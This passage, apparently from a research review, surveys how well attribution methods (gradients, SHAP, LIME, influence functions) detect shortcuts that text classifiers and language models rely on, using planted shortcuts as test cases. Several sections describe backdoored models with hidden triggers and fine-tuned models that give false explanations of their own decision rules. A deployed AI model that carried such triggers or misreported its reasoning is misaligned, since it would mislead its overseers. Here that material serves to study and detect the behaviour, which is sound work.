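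A simpler check is to test the highest-scoring tokens on held-out texts. Suppose no token matters and the noise in each token's mean has a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest of 30,000 means will then be around 0.04, but that token's expected mean on new texts is zero. A developer can use half of the corpus to choose 50 candidates and the other half to test only those, each at a significance level of 0.1%. This also removes most of the exaggeration in the top scores. Near-duplicate texts have to go into the same half, or the second half will partly repeat the first.

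Confidence intervals should treat the document, not the occurrence, as the unit, as with word counts. Suppose "boring" appears five times in each of 40 reviews, and its scores within a review have a correlation of 0.8. Treating the 200 scores as independent makes the standard error about half what it should be, so a z that appears to be 4 is about 2. A bootstrap that draws whole documents with replacement and recomputes the average each time avoids this mistake. If many documents come from one author or program, like the "redirect talk:" comments that Ebert and colleagues found, resampling authors or programs would be better.

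If the model is fixed and the scores are exact, the mean absolute score is an ordinary average, so this bootstrap works for it. Whitehouse and colleagues address a harder problem because their intervals are for the SHAP values of the true relationship between features and outcome, and the researcher has to estimate that relationship. They also assume that mixed inputs fall within the range of the data, an assumption that mixtures of two reviews will usually violate.

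Gnasso's intervals are for a version of SAGE that uses conditional distributions and measures how well subsets of features reproduce the model's own output. In simulations with five continuous features and 500 observations, his 95% intervals contained the true value in 91% to 96% of runs. This coverage may not hold for language models, whose vocabularies contain thousands of discrete tokens.

### Adding direction and uncertainty to a ranking

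In *ϕ-Table*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) propose reporting a small regression table alongside the SHAP ranking. They fit a linear regression that predicts the model's output from the features with the highest mean absolute SHAP values. The table lists each feature's importance, coefficient, standard error, confidence interval and p-value. For the table as a whole, they also report fidelity, which is the share of variance in the model's output that the regression explains, and stability, which measures how little the coefficients change when the explanation sample is resampled.

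The table shows importance and direction separately. If a model depends on the square of a feature that is symmetric around zero, the feature can have a high SHAP value and a coefficient of zero. The token "10" might show this pattern in film reviews, since "10/10" and "2/10" push the prediction in opposite directions. A high rank without a clear direction would be a reason to read some of the texts.

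In a simulation with known effects, the regression always gave the right sign for features with a linear effect, but about 56% of the selected features had no clear direction. Results varied widely across seven real tables. For data from a power plant, fidelity was 0.98 and every selected feature had a clear direction. For bike rentals, fidelity was 0.40, and the confidence intervals of 36% of the selected features included zero. The coefficients for California house prices were unstable even though fidelity was nearly 0.8, so a good fit does not guarantee reliable signs.

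Kim and colleagues tested only regression on tabular data. A linear model of a few words would probably have low fidelity for a transformer that reads whole sentences. The p-values also do not correct for feature selection, so they would be too small for 20 words chosen from 30,000. The bootstrap resamples the data but does not retrain the model.

### What changes when the model is retrained

Statistical tests on one model's scores don't account for the randomness of training, as *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) notes about inference with SHAP values. Rönnqvist and colleagues measured its effect by retraining on different parts of a corpus. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) reports that even classifiers trained on the same French news articles, with similar accuracy, can give different explanations for texts they label identically.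 A logistic regression on linguistic features did not have this problem but was less accurate.

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, examined when this happens. For each task they fine-tuned 200 classifiers that differed only in the random seed, kept a set with similar accuracy, and computed scores with layer-wise relevance propagation. They then correlated each model's scores for a text with the average scores of the other models.

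When every sentence contained either "John" or "James" and the name determined the class, the correlation was nearly perfect. When a random word replaced "James", the correlation fell to about 0.7 for sentences without "John". The models still classified everything correctly, but the evidence for the second class was now the absence of "John", and attribution methods can score only words that are present. A ranking would therefore give no obvious sign that a classifier treats a missing rating as evidence of a positive review. The scores were also less stable when the task was to tell news from opinion than when it was to tell astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts, probably because the sciences have more distinctive vocabularies.

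Correlated features make rankings especially unstable. Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay stable across retraining and order every pair of features. The core of the proof is that if two equally good models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, any fixed order is wrong for one of the models. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed unstable rankings. They recommend averaging SHAP values over many models and reporting a tie when the difference is too small to trust.

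Suppose two words' average scores differ by 0.05, and the difference is normally distributed across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single model will then rank the words in the wrong order about 31% of the time. Averaging over 11 models reduces this to about 5%. But the average describes what the training procedure tends to produce. A developer about to release one model needs to know what that model relies on, even if another seed would have produced a model that relies on something else.

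Agreement between seeds does not prove reliance either. The correlation of 0.7 in Loncour and colleagues' sentences without a name may partly reflect higher scores for words at the beginning and end of a sentence. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) describes a more direct test, in which researchers fine-tuned models on randomised data, where there was nothing to learn and accuracy stayed at chance. Over thousands of texts, the top-scoring tokens still showed patterns that recurred across seeds and that random noise could not explain. Plain gradients showed the strongest position bias in five of six comparisons.

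A pattern in the averages that comes from the attribution method and the model's design would persist even with a large corpus, a strict significance threshold and a dozen seeds. A developer could detect it by training the same classifier on shuffled labels and computing the same averages. If a token ranks equally high in both sets of averages, its rank comes from something other than the link between words and labels.

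## Experiments with shortcuts planted on purpose

Researchers can plant a shortcut in the training data, rather than shuffling the labels so that a model has nothing to learn. If they then confirm that the model uses the shortcut, they know which tokens should rank highest and can score an attribution method against that answer. They can't do this with natural data, because nobody has a complete list of what a model relies on.

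The substitutes for such a list also have problems. Some researchers compare attributions with the words people find important, but a model may reach the same answer in a different way. Others delete the highest-scoring words and measure how much the prediction changes, but this undervalues words that can substitute for each other. For generative models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adds that attribution methods can spread their scores very differently from one generated token to the next, which makes such tests harder to compare.

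### A protocol for text classifiers

Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in SST-2, IMDB and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. They enlarged each dataset by 20% by copying some of its texts, inserting special symbols into the copies, and labelling each copy according to its symbols, regardless of what the text said. They trained one model on the enlarged dataset and another with the same architecture on the original, checked that the first model used the shortcut, and then computed its attributions.

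The researchers tried three types of shortcut. In the single-token type, "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1. In the token-in-context type, these symbols determine the label only if another special symbol is also present. In the ordered-pair type, both symbols appear and the one that comes first determines the label. The last two types are more like film ratings, in which a "3" means little without "out of 10" after it. For these two types, they also put single symbols into some of the original texts without changing the labels, so that a symbol alone would not mark a text as artificial.

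Two checks establish that the model uses the shortcut, both on a test set where every text contains the shortcut and the label follows it. The model trained on the enlarged data should be right almost every time, and models trained this way scored at least 99.7%. The model trained on the original data should do no better than chance, because a higher score would mean that something other than the symbols could be revealing the label. Those models scored 50%. On the unmodified test sets, planting a shortcut lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so the shortcut would not have been noticeable from ordinary accuracy figures.

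The main measure is precision at *k*, where *k* is the number of planted symbols that make up the shortcut:

$$\text{precision at }k=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(x)\cap G(x)|}{k}$$

Here *D* is the test set, $G(x)$ is the set of planted symbols in text *x*, and $\mathrm{top}_k(x)$ contains the *k* highest-scoring tokens, where *k* is 1 for a single token and 2 for the other two types. In a text of 20 tokens, a random ranking would have a precision of .05 for a single token and .10 for a pair. Bastings and colleagues also report the mean rank, which is how far down the ranking a reader must go, on average, to find all the planted symbols.

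### The best method depends on the model

The table shows precision on IMDB for BERT and for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text one token at a time. The integrated gradients scores explain the logit.

| Method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: pair | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | .99 | .87 | .96 | 1.00 | .50 | .52 |
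| Mean of the gradient's entries | .41 | .38 | .41 | .25 | .27 | .20 |
| Gradient times input | .59 | .35 | .50 | 1.00 | .35 | .81 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | .99 | .62 | .61 | 1.00 | .71 | .79 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | .28 | .47 | .27 | .99 | .67 | .79 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | .99 | .77 | .71 | 1.00 | .66 | .80 |

On BERT, the gradient norm reaches a precision of .99 or more in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. Averaging the gradient's entries instead of taking its norm reduces precision to between .34 and .46, probably because positive and negative entries cancel. To find all the planted symbols in the toxic comments, a reader would have to check only the top one or two tokens by gradient norm, but the top 43 to 74 by the mean.

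On the LSTM, the gradient norm has a precision of .50 to .56 for every two-symbol shortcut, as it would if it found only one of the two symbols. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because it has skip connections around its layers. Gradient times input does poorly on BERT, but on the LSTM it finds the single-token shortcut in every text. On an LSTM of the same design, its precision falls to .35 for a token in context on IMDB, so a developer who tested it only on single tokens would overestimate its reliability.

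The precision of integrated gradients on BERT ranges from .10 to .99, and much of this variation depends on the baseline input. For single tokens in IMDB, precision is .28 with the padding token as baseline, .59 with a vector of zeros and .99 with the mask token. In SST-2, the padding token does best at .79, compared with .71 for the mask token and .29 for zeros. With zeros, integrated gradients has the same precision as gradient times input in all nine BERT settings. This may be because BERT rescales each token's vector to a standard size before its first layer, so shrinking the vector towards zero changes almost nothing until the very end of the path.

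These figures come from one trained model per setting, and another seed might well change them. But the gap between the gradient norm and the mean on BERT is so large in all nine settings that chance is unlikely to explain it.

### Which errors an average can correct

A corpus statistic can reveal a shortcut even when the attribution method has low precision in single texts. Suppose a method ranks the planted symbol first in 400 of 1,000 reviews, and in the other 600 it ranks a different ordinary word first nearly every time. The precision is only .40, but counting first places would easily reveal the shortcut, because the symbol has 400 and no other word has more than a few.

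Averaging cannot correct an error that recurs in every text. If a method always gives the second symbol of a pair a score near zero, that symbol's average score is near zero however large the corpus is. Precision in single texts does not distinguish such errors from those that vary between texts and average out. A developer who plans to rank words over a corpus should therefore compute that ranking on a model with a planted shortcut before choosing a method, and not rely on precision alone.

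When the attribution scores are good, averaging them can make a planted shortcut easy to see. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) studies BERT classifiers with planted triggers, which are rare tokens that make the model output a label chosen by the attacker. Averaged over all texts that contain a trigger, the scores of "mn", "mb" and "tq" are far higher than those of ordinary words. However, someone who did not know which texts contained a trigger would have to rank these tokens against every other rare word in the corpus, and a penalty on rare words would lower their rank.

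### Rehearsing on a model with a known shortcut

A planted feature shows where attributions should fall only if the model has to use it. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) re-examined an earlier image dataset in which every dog and every bird had a background that matched its label. A model trained on these images also did well when it saw only the animal, so the earlier researchers could not be sure that attributions should fall only on the background, as they had assumed.

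Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by first weakening the original evidence. For a task with two classes, they keep each label with probability *r* and flip it otherwise. They then change the inputs in a way that depends on the new labels. A model that ignores the planted change has an expected accuracy of at most

$$p^*=\max(r,\,1-r)$$

so a model that reliably does better must use the change. If *r* is 1/2, nothing in the original text helps. On 1,000 test texts, even an accuracy of 55% would then occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

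For their text experiment, they gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative. An LSTM with an attention layer reached over 97% accuracy, which it could only do by using the articles. But the articles received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words, so averaging attention over the corpus would not have singled them out.

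In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. Those in the other half were randomly set to all "a" or all "the". When the informative articles were in the first half, one model's attention was concentrated on them, but this pattern did not hold consistently across training runs. Over 11 runs, the informative articles received 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points. When the informative articles were in the second half, they received 12.0%, and the uninformative ones received about as much.

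These results are strong evidence against reading attention weights as scores for words, at least in this kind of network. The attention layer may still have used the articles, though, because an LSTM's vector for "beer" also contains information about the "the" before it, which attention to "beer" could pass on.

Zhou and colleagues also tested rationale models, which select some of the words and classify the text from those alone. In the simpler experiment, these models selected the articles almost perfectly. In the harder one, they also selected uninformative articles, which would mislead a reader about what the model used.

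Their other experiments use images of birds altered with watermarks, blurring and other changes. SHAP, the best of the five attribution methods, assigned an average of 69% of its attribution to the changed region. That region covered 40% of the image, but nearly all of the attribution should have gone there. The methods often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence, even though a model can use either.

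They recommend that, before analysing a real model, a developer train one that is certain to use a known feature and check that the planned method highlights it. This takes little compute for a classifier, and the developer can use the same texts, model design and corpus statistic as in the real analysis.

An experiment with a known answer can also expose faulty attribution software. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks by hand, including one where some inputs could not affect the predicted probabilities. A popular program for DeepLIFT, a method that compares a network's activity with its activity on a baseline input, gave these inputs large scores. The error averaged 62.9 and fell to zero once Lee and colleagues corrected a misplaced normalisation step in the program. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) proposes a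 similar check for models that work with code. The check inserts noise, keeps only the cases where the output stays the same, and tests whether the noise scores close to zero.

### When nobody knows what to look for

In all these tests, the researchers know which feature to look for, but a developer usually does not. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined this difference, using only images, in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and planted a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class. A model counted as using the shortcut if adding it to images from other classes made the model assign more than 85% of them to that class. For a clean model, the figure had to stay below 10%.

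When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at images containing it, the attribution maps usually highlighted the tag, but the maps of clean models often did too. The table shows how closely the maps of tagged images matched a map that marks only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical.

| Images | Gradient: model uses tag | Gradient: clean model | Integrated gradients: model uses tag | Integrated gradients: clean model |
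|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | .65 | .56 | .67 | .46 |
| Knees | .51 | .42 | .47 | .41 |
| Dogs | .71 | .76 | .79 | .77 |

For dogs, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better in the clean model than in the model that relied on the tag. Someone who saw only the clean model's maps could easily conclude that that model used a shortcut. The methods did badly on the blurred background even when the researchers knew about it.

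Adebayo and colleagues compared both models' maps on images without the shortcut, to imitate a user who does not know about it. They concluded that the maps would not alert such a user. But the numbers are hard to interpret. The maps for hands did differ, since their similarity was between .35 and .39 for three of the four methods, which is weak by the researchers' own scale. However, two clean models from different training runs might differ as much, and a difference between maps gives the user no particular reason to suspect a tag.

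Their study with 200 people is easier to interpret. Participants saw a dog classifier's predictions, usually with an explanation, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the model. Without a warning about possible shortcuts, those who saw attribution maps gave the faulty model a median of 3, and those who saw no explanation gave it a 4. With a warning, the median for attribution maps was still 3. Only people who had both a warning and a method that tests for named concepts, such as "tag", clearly rejected the model, with a median of 2.

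Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations contain more information than these results suggest. They objected that Adebayo and colleagues' similarity measures have no clear zero point. In one of their tests, heatmaps of pure noise scored .965 on the measure for known shortcuts, while ideal heatmaps scored 1.000.

Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 image classifiers with a planted shortcut and 100 without it. They then trained another classifier to tell from a single explanation heatmap which group a model belonged to, and tested it on models it had not seen. With integrated gradients, it was right 72% to 83% of the time for flat shapes and at least 98% of the time for three-dimensional ones (chance is 50%). For the three-dimensional shapes, it nearly always succeeded even on images from unrelated classes with no trace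 of the shortcut. The researchers saw nothing obvious in those heatmaps that would warn a person.

This is good evidence that attributions contain information about shortcuts that people miss, but it does little to help a developer with one model and an unknown shortcut. The second classifier learned from explanations of 140 models with labels for one particular shortcut, and anyone who could produce that training set would already know what to look for.

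Ranking words over a corpus may suffer less from this problem than inspecting images does. The hardest condition in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments withholds every image that contains the shortcut, while a corpus average includes any shortcut that occurs in the corpus. False alarms are a more serious concern for text, because a long list of words gives the reader many chances to find one that looks suspicious.

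Developers can also look for unknown flaws without attribution. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model found planted flaws in clinical prediction models in 96% of blinded runs, using only the inputs it sent and the outputs it received. A script written for the purpose found all of them. The clinical models were not language models, however, and a developer cannot search the possible inputs to a text model in the same way.

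### Planted shortcuts in generative models

Tests on generative models have so far used small ones. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to answer any prompt containing the trigger word "Bumfuzzle" with one fixed Chinese character. They also made a second version that responds to the trigger more reliably but is worse at other tasks. The table shows roughly what share of the positive attribution fell on the trigger, averaged over 1,000 prompts. The average for sampled Shapley values, which estimate SHAP values from random orders of the tokens, covers 100 prompts.

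| Method | First version | More reliable version |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting one token at a time | .078 | 1.000 |
| Sampled Shapley values | .057 | .669 |
| LIME | .018 | .367 |
| KernelSHAP | .013 | .135 |
| Integrated gradients | −.006 | .040 |

Integrated gradients does worst on both versions. Lee and colleagues suggest that its straight path between two tokens passes through points that correspond to no word. The low scores in the first column are harder to explain. Deletion measures a token's effect directly, so its score of .078 may mean that deleting other words also disturbed the output. If so, the trigger may not be solely responsible for the output, and the low scores are only partly due to flaws in the methods. The second version gives a fairer test but is less like an ordinary model.

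In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment with 720 fine-tuned copies of Gemma-2-2B. Each copy receives ten named fields and makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of them. Some copies learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation based on other fields, and the rest learned no explanation.

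A language model was then given ten of a copy's decisions, with or without the output of an interpretability tool, and wrote down its guess at the rule. A second language model applied that rule to 90 new cases. When a copy's explanation of itself was true, asking for it worked at least as well as any tool. When the explanation was false or missing, gradient-based attribution raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Several methods that read the copy's internal activity did not reliably raise accuracy. Their output mostly reflected which field and value the copy had read, whether or not the decision depended on them.

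So gradients contain useful information about what a generative model relies on, but the gain is small for a task with only ten candidates, and a ranking over a vocabulary has tens of thousands. On the other hand, the tools were given only ten cases per copy. The methods ranked in the same order with up to 50 cases, but the effect of using thousands is unknown.

Scoring internal features instead of words does not remove these difficulties. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used pairs of texts that differed only in a small piece of sentiment. Attribution to sparse autoencoder features, which a second network finds in a model's internal activity, detected inserted sentiment with an AUROC of .792 (.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Deleted sentiment, like the missing watermarks, was hard to detect, with an AUROC of .520.

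A high attribution score across many prompts may also fail to identify the cause. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models with a planted trigger that makes them answer in French. In one 8-billion-parameter model, three late-layer features were among the top 20 by attribution on 92%, 92% and 68% of prompts. The paper uses this model to show why attribution needs a separate causal test, since a feature can help produce the French words without controlling the switch to French.

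### Natural, partial and abstract shortcuts

Most planted shortcuts are easier to find than natural ones. The symbols Bastings and colleagues planted are new to the vocabulary, so the model learns their embeddings from the modified data alone, which may make them stand out. They also determine the label perfectly. A rating in a film review usually comes with prose that supports the same label, so a model can combine the two, and there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them. In Ebert and colleagues' IMDB clusters, the gradient norm found ratings but integrated gradients did not, so the results on BERT carry over to at least one natural shortcut.

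*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* comes closer to natural conditions by inserting real actors' names into film reviews. When each name appeared in 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews, always with the same label, a name linked to the wrong label reduced GPT-2's accuracy by 33 percentage points on average. At 0.1%, the effect depended on the name. The name linked to positive reviews reduced accuracy on negative ones by about 15 points in two of four models and by less than one point in the other two. Because a rare correlation can strongly affect one model and barely affect another, researchers have to check that a model learned the shortcut before concluding that an attribution method missed it.

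Accuracy still fell by 4 points when the names, which again appeared in 0.1% of reviews, matched the expected label only 80% of the time. The comparison of attribution methods used names that always matched, so these experiments don't show how well the methods detect an imperfect shortcut that causes only a small loss.

The same study looked at reviews without inserted names. In one that ended "Rating: 4/10", its method based on attention heads gave "10" the highest score, while LIME scored "vampire" highest and integrated gradients scored "annoy" highest. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so it can recognise the rating only when it reaches the "10". A ranking for such models may list the last token of a phrase and miss the number that carries the meaning. The method could also give a full stop a high score simply because the model has gathered information from the whole sentence there.

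Some shortcuts, such as a grammatical pattern or the overlap between a premise and a hypothesis, have no token to highlight. Bastings and colleagues left these shortcuts out because a reader could hardly infer such a rule from a dozen highlighted texts, and they note that attribution to training examples may suit these cases better. High precision on planted symbols is therefore not evidence that a method can reveal an abstract shortcut.

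*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the interpretability of models with planted behaviours depends strongly on how they were trained. Fine-tuning a finished model on one conspicuous trigger may produce a simpler mechanism than the one behind a correlation that the model picked up among thousands of others. A method that succeeds on the trigger therefore still needs testing on natural text, though one that fails is unlikely to do better on the natural correlation.

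## Attribution to training examples and to features inside the model

Word scores cannot identify a cue such as word overlap between a premise and a hypothesis, which a model may treat as a sign of entailment. In HANS, the test set for this shortcut, every hypothesis consists entirely of words from its premise, so even perfect scores would highlight nearly every word in the hypothesis. Ranking words across the corpus would not help either, because the shared words differ from pair to pair.

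One way around this is to score training examples instead of words and look for what the highest-scoring ones have in common. Another is to work with features inside a model, which may respond to properties that no single word carries.

### Influence functions

The influence of a training example on a prediction is the amount by which the prediction would change if somebody removed the example and retrained the model. Measuring this for 10,000 examples would take 10,000 training runs. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought from statistics to neural networks in 2017, estimate it from a single trained model:

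$$I(z,z')=\nabla_\theta L(z')^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Here *z* is the training example, *z′* the test text, *L* the loss and θ the model's parameters. The gradient for *z* shows how the training example affects the parameters, and the gradient for *z′* shows how the loss on the test text changes with the parameters. The matrix *H* contains the second derivatives of the average training loss and measures how strongly the training data constrain the parameters. If $L(z')$ is the loss for the label the model predicted, a positive score means that removing the training example would make the model less confident in that label.

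A one-parameter example shows how accurate the estimate can be. Suppose a model always predicts the mean of its training values, which are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the loss is half the squared error. At the mean of 4, the gradient for the value 10 is −6 and *H* is 1. Dividing by the number of training values gives an estimate that removing the 10 lowers the mean by 6/5 = 1.2. The mean actually falls by 1.5, to 2.5. With 100 values, the estimate would be only 1% too small.

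The formula is less reliable for a neural network. It assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens, and that *H* has an inverse, which users usually have to ensure by adding a constant to it. It is also slow to compute. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, needed about ten minutes on one GPU to score 10,000 training examples for a single test text. At that rate, 10,000 test texts would take about 69 days.

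### Testing for a suspected artefact

Han and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 10,000 examples from SST-2 and on 10,000 from MNLI, and first checked the influence scores by removing training examples and retraining. Removing the 10% of examples with the most positive influence lowered the model's confidence by 6.0% for sentiment and 11.6% for inference, averaged over five seeds. Removing a random 10% lowered it by 1.7% for sentiment and raised it by 0.1% for inference. The results are less clear for negative influence. In the inference task, removing the examples with the most negative influence raised confidence by 2.0%, but removing those with almost no influence also raised it by 1.0%, and the error ranges overlap. Each removal took out 1,000 examples, so the check is weak evidence about the score of any single example.

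In one example, the model correctly predicted that "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" entails "The secretary encouraged the manager". The training pairs that most influenced this prediction had nothing to do with offices. In one, the premise and hypothesis were both "Because you're having fun", and in others the hypothesis repeated much of the premise, sometimes in a different order. A reader could guess from these pairs that word overlap matters, but not from seeing the word "secretary" highlighted.

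To measure the pattern, they computed the overlap between premise and hypothesis in every training pair and fitted a curve for each test pair:

$$\text{overlap}=a+b\,s+c\,s^2$$

The variable *s* is the training pair's influence in standard deviations. A positive *c* means the most influential pairs, whether they support the prediction or oppose it, have the most overlap. The average *c* was 0.0033 for pairs from HANS and 0.00065 for 50 ordinary pairs from MNLI. If *b* is zero, the HANS average implies that a training pair five standard deviations from the average influence would have about 8 percentage points more overlap than a pair of average influence. The MNLI average implies a difference of under 2 points. Han and colleagues conclude that the model relies on overlap less when it reads ordinary pairs.

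The result could also arise because influence partly measures similarity. A training pair scores highly when its gradient resembles the test pair's. Test pairs in HANS have complete overlap, so training pairs with high overlap may score highly because they resemble the test pairs, whether or not overlap affects the prediction. The average *c* was 3.3 thousandths both when the model predicted entailment and when it did not, which fits this explanation well.

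An experiment with negation raises the same doubt. When the researchers negated the hypotheses of the HANS pairs labelled as entailments, *c* for overlap fell from 3.05 to 0.53 thousandths, which they interpret as competition between two artefacts. But in their example, negation also reduced the overlap in the test pair, since only four of the seven words in the negated hypothesis, "The lawyers did not see the professor", occur in the premise. The researchers acknowledge that finding an artefact in the influential examples is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model used it.

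Han and colleagues also compared influence with word scores. Training examples that contained the test sentence's highest-scoring word tended to have more influence for sentiment, as one would hope, but less for inference. They take this as a sign that word scores suit sentiment better than inference. But they scored words with gradient times input, which did badly on BERT in Bastings and colleagues' experiments, so that choice may explain some of the disagreement.

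A tighter comparison uses only training examples with the same label. In *Influence Tuning*, Han and Tsvetkov (2021) trained BERT to tell long sentences from short ones. They put one marker in front of 90% of the short sentences and another in front of 90% of the long ones. For a long sentence with the usual marker, long training sentences with the same marker had more influence than long ones with the other marker, by an average of 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1. Since both groups have the same label and similar lengths, the marker is the likely reason.

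Their score drops *H* and takes the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

$$I(z,z')=\frac{\nabla_\theta L(z)\cdot\nabla_\theta L(z')}{\lVert\nabla_\theta L(z)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla_\theta L(z')\rVert}$$

Dividing by the lengths prevents a few training examples with very large gradients from dominating the results for nearly every test text. Han and Tsvetkov also trained models to shrink the gap by adding its square to the loss. In their controlled tests, this removed more of the reliance than adversarial training, which penalises a model if its internal vectors reveal the cue.

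A gap in influence does not prove reliance. Han and Tsvetkov show that if the cosine score uses only the final layer's parameters for the label, it equals the cosine similarity between the classifier's final vectors for the two texts. In that case, a gap shows that those vectors represent the cue, but a model can represent a cue without using it. This comparison and the overlap curve also require somebody to think of the cue first.

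### Scoring the words in influential examples

Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, try to remove that requirement with training-feature attribution. They find the training examples that most influence a prediction, then score the words in those examples, for instance by the gradient of the influence with respect to each word's embedding. This can reveal a word that the test text doesn't contain. To summarise the results, they take the 10% of training examples with the most positive influence and the 10% with the most negative, and count how often each word is the top-scoring word in an example. Alternatively, they train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart by their words and list the words with the largest weights.

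Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested three cues with BERT. They inserted "dragon" into 30% of SST-2's positive training sentences and "lizard" into 30% of the negative ones. They also looked for ratings in 100 IMDB reviews, and for word overlap in HANS pairs that BERT misclassified as entailments. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method found the cue. A method counts as finding a rating if one of its top five words is a number from 1 to 10. It counts as finding overlap if its top word occurs in both halves of the training pair, which a random word did 16.7% of the time.

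| Method | Planted word | Rating | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, words of the test text | 12.1 | 64 | – |
| Integrated gradients, words of the test text | 13.5 | 78 | – |
| Influential examples, all words equal | 0 | 0 | 32.0 |
| Influential examples, gradient | 50.6 | 98 | 37.9 |
| Influential examples, integrated gradients | 30.1 | 78 | 39.5 |
| Influential examples, word classifier | 67.0 | 48 | – |
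| Similar examples, gradient | 48.7 | 84 | 71.6 |
| Similar examples, integrated gradients | 46.8 | 53 | 80.9 |
| Similar examples, word classifier | 99.0 | 99 | – |

The similar examples are the training texts whose vectors inside the model are closest to the test text's vector. They do better than influence functions in most rows of the table. The best method for single words uses no gradients. It collects the training texts nearest to and farthest from the test text and finds the words that distinguish the two groups.

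The results in the first two rows are suspicious, because a planted word is the easiest cue for word scores to find. Pezeshkpour and colleagues reduced each word's gradient to one number by averaging its entries, partly because an average has a sign and a norm does not. Bastings and colleagues attribute the poor result to this averaging. In their own test on BERT, with a single token planted in SST-2, averaging gave a precision of .41 to .43, while the norm gave .99.

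The objection is probably right, although it does not explain why 12% is so far below 41%. The experiments planted different words in different ways, which may account for the rest of the gap. Pezeshkpour and colleagues also averaged the entries when they scored words in training examples, so the norm might improve those rows too. But word scores with a precision near .99 would leave little room for improvement, so the table is weak evidence that finding a cue that is a word requires training examples.

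The case for the method therefore rests on cues like overlap, and most of that result may come from choosing the examples rather than scoring their words. Treating all words in the influential examples as equal already gives 32.0%, and scoring the words adds only six to eight points. There is no such comparison for the 71.6% and 80.9% obtained with similar examples. The nearest neighbours of a pair with complete overlap probably also have high overlap, in which case almost any word would count as a success.

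A case from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, is more persuasive. The researchers read the most influential training examples for the model's mistakes and noticed that their questions often had the same form as the test question, such as "Is X the same as Y?". Changing these questions to "Is X different from Y?" should reverse every answer, but only 23% of predictions flipped. An equivalent rewording, which should change nothing, flipped 10%. So the model seems to handle this form of question badly, and the researchers would probably not have thought of this test from a ranking of words. The form has no particular link with "yes" or "no" across the dataset, so the problem is a weakness of the model but not an artefact in the usual sense.

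In a user study, nine graduate students tried to name planted adjectives, first names or pronouns after seeing ten misclassified reviews, and could also test their own inputs. They succeeded 3.7% of the time when they saw influential training reviews, 31.6% when they saw word scores for the test review, and 47.0% when they saw word scores within influential training reviews. The 3.7% figure is believable because film reviews are long and most students gave up early. With nine people, the gap between 31.6% and 47.0% could easily be chance, and the word scores again came from a method that Bastings and colleagues had found inadequate.

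### Whether influential examples contain the cause

Retraining offers a stricter test of influence scores. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, once on everything and once without the sentences containing a particular grammatical construction or fact. They kept the test sentences that the full model got right and the reduced model got wrong, so the removed sentences must have made the difference. A good influence score should rank the removed sentences near the top.

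To isolate the construction, they subtracted the influence on a wrong sentence, such as "The boy hurt herself", from the influence on the correct one. With the best approximation of *H*, when the construction was a quantifier after "there", as in "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring training sentences contained it. The figure was at most 35% for facts and at most 30% for words like "himself", although a standard search engine formula that matches words found sentences containing words like "himself" every time.

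Many of the misses were still relevant. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" may well help a model learn when to write "himself". But for facts, 66% of the top ten sentences from Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two things involved, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." made up 22%, partly overlapping with these groups. Sindlinger and colleagues blame the division by gradient length, which Han and Tsvetkov also use to counter outliers, because it gives too much weight to a single mention in a very short text.

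They also note that influence scores for single examples can miss the effects of groups, which matters a great deal for shortcuts. If 5,000 training reviews contain ratings, removing one changes almost nothing, so each may get a tiny score even though together they taught the model to rely on ratings.

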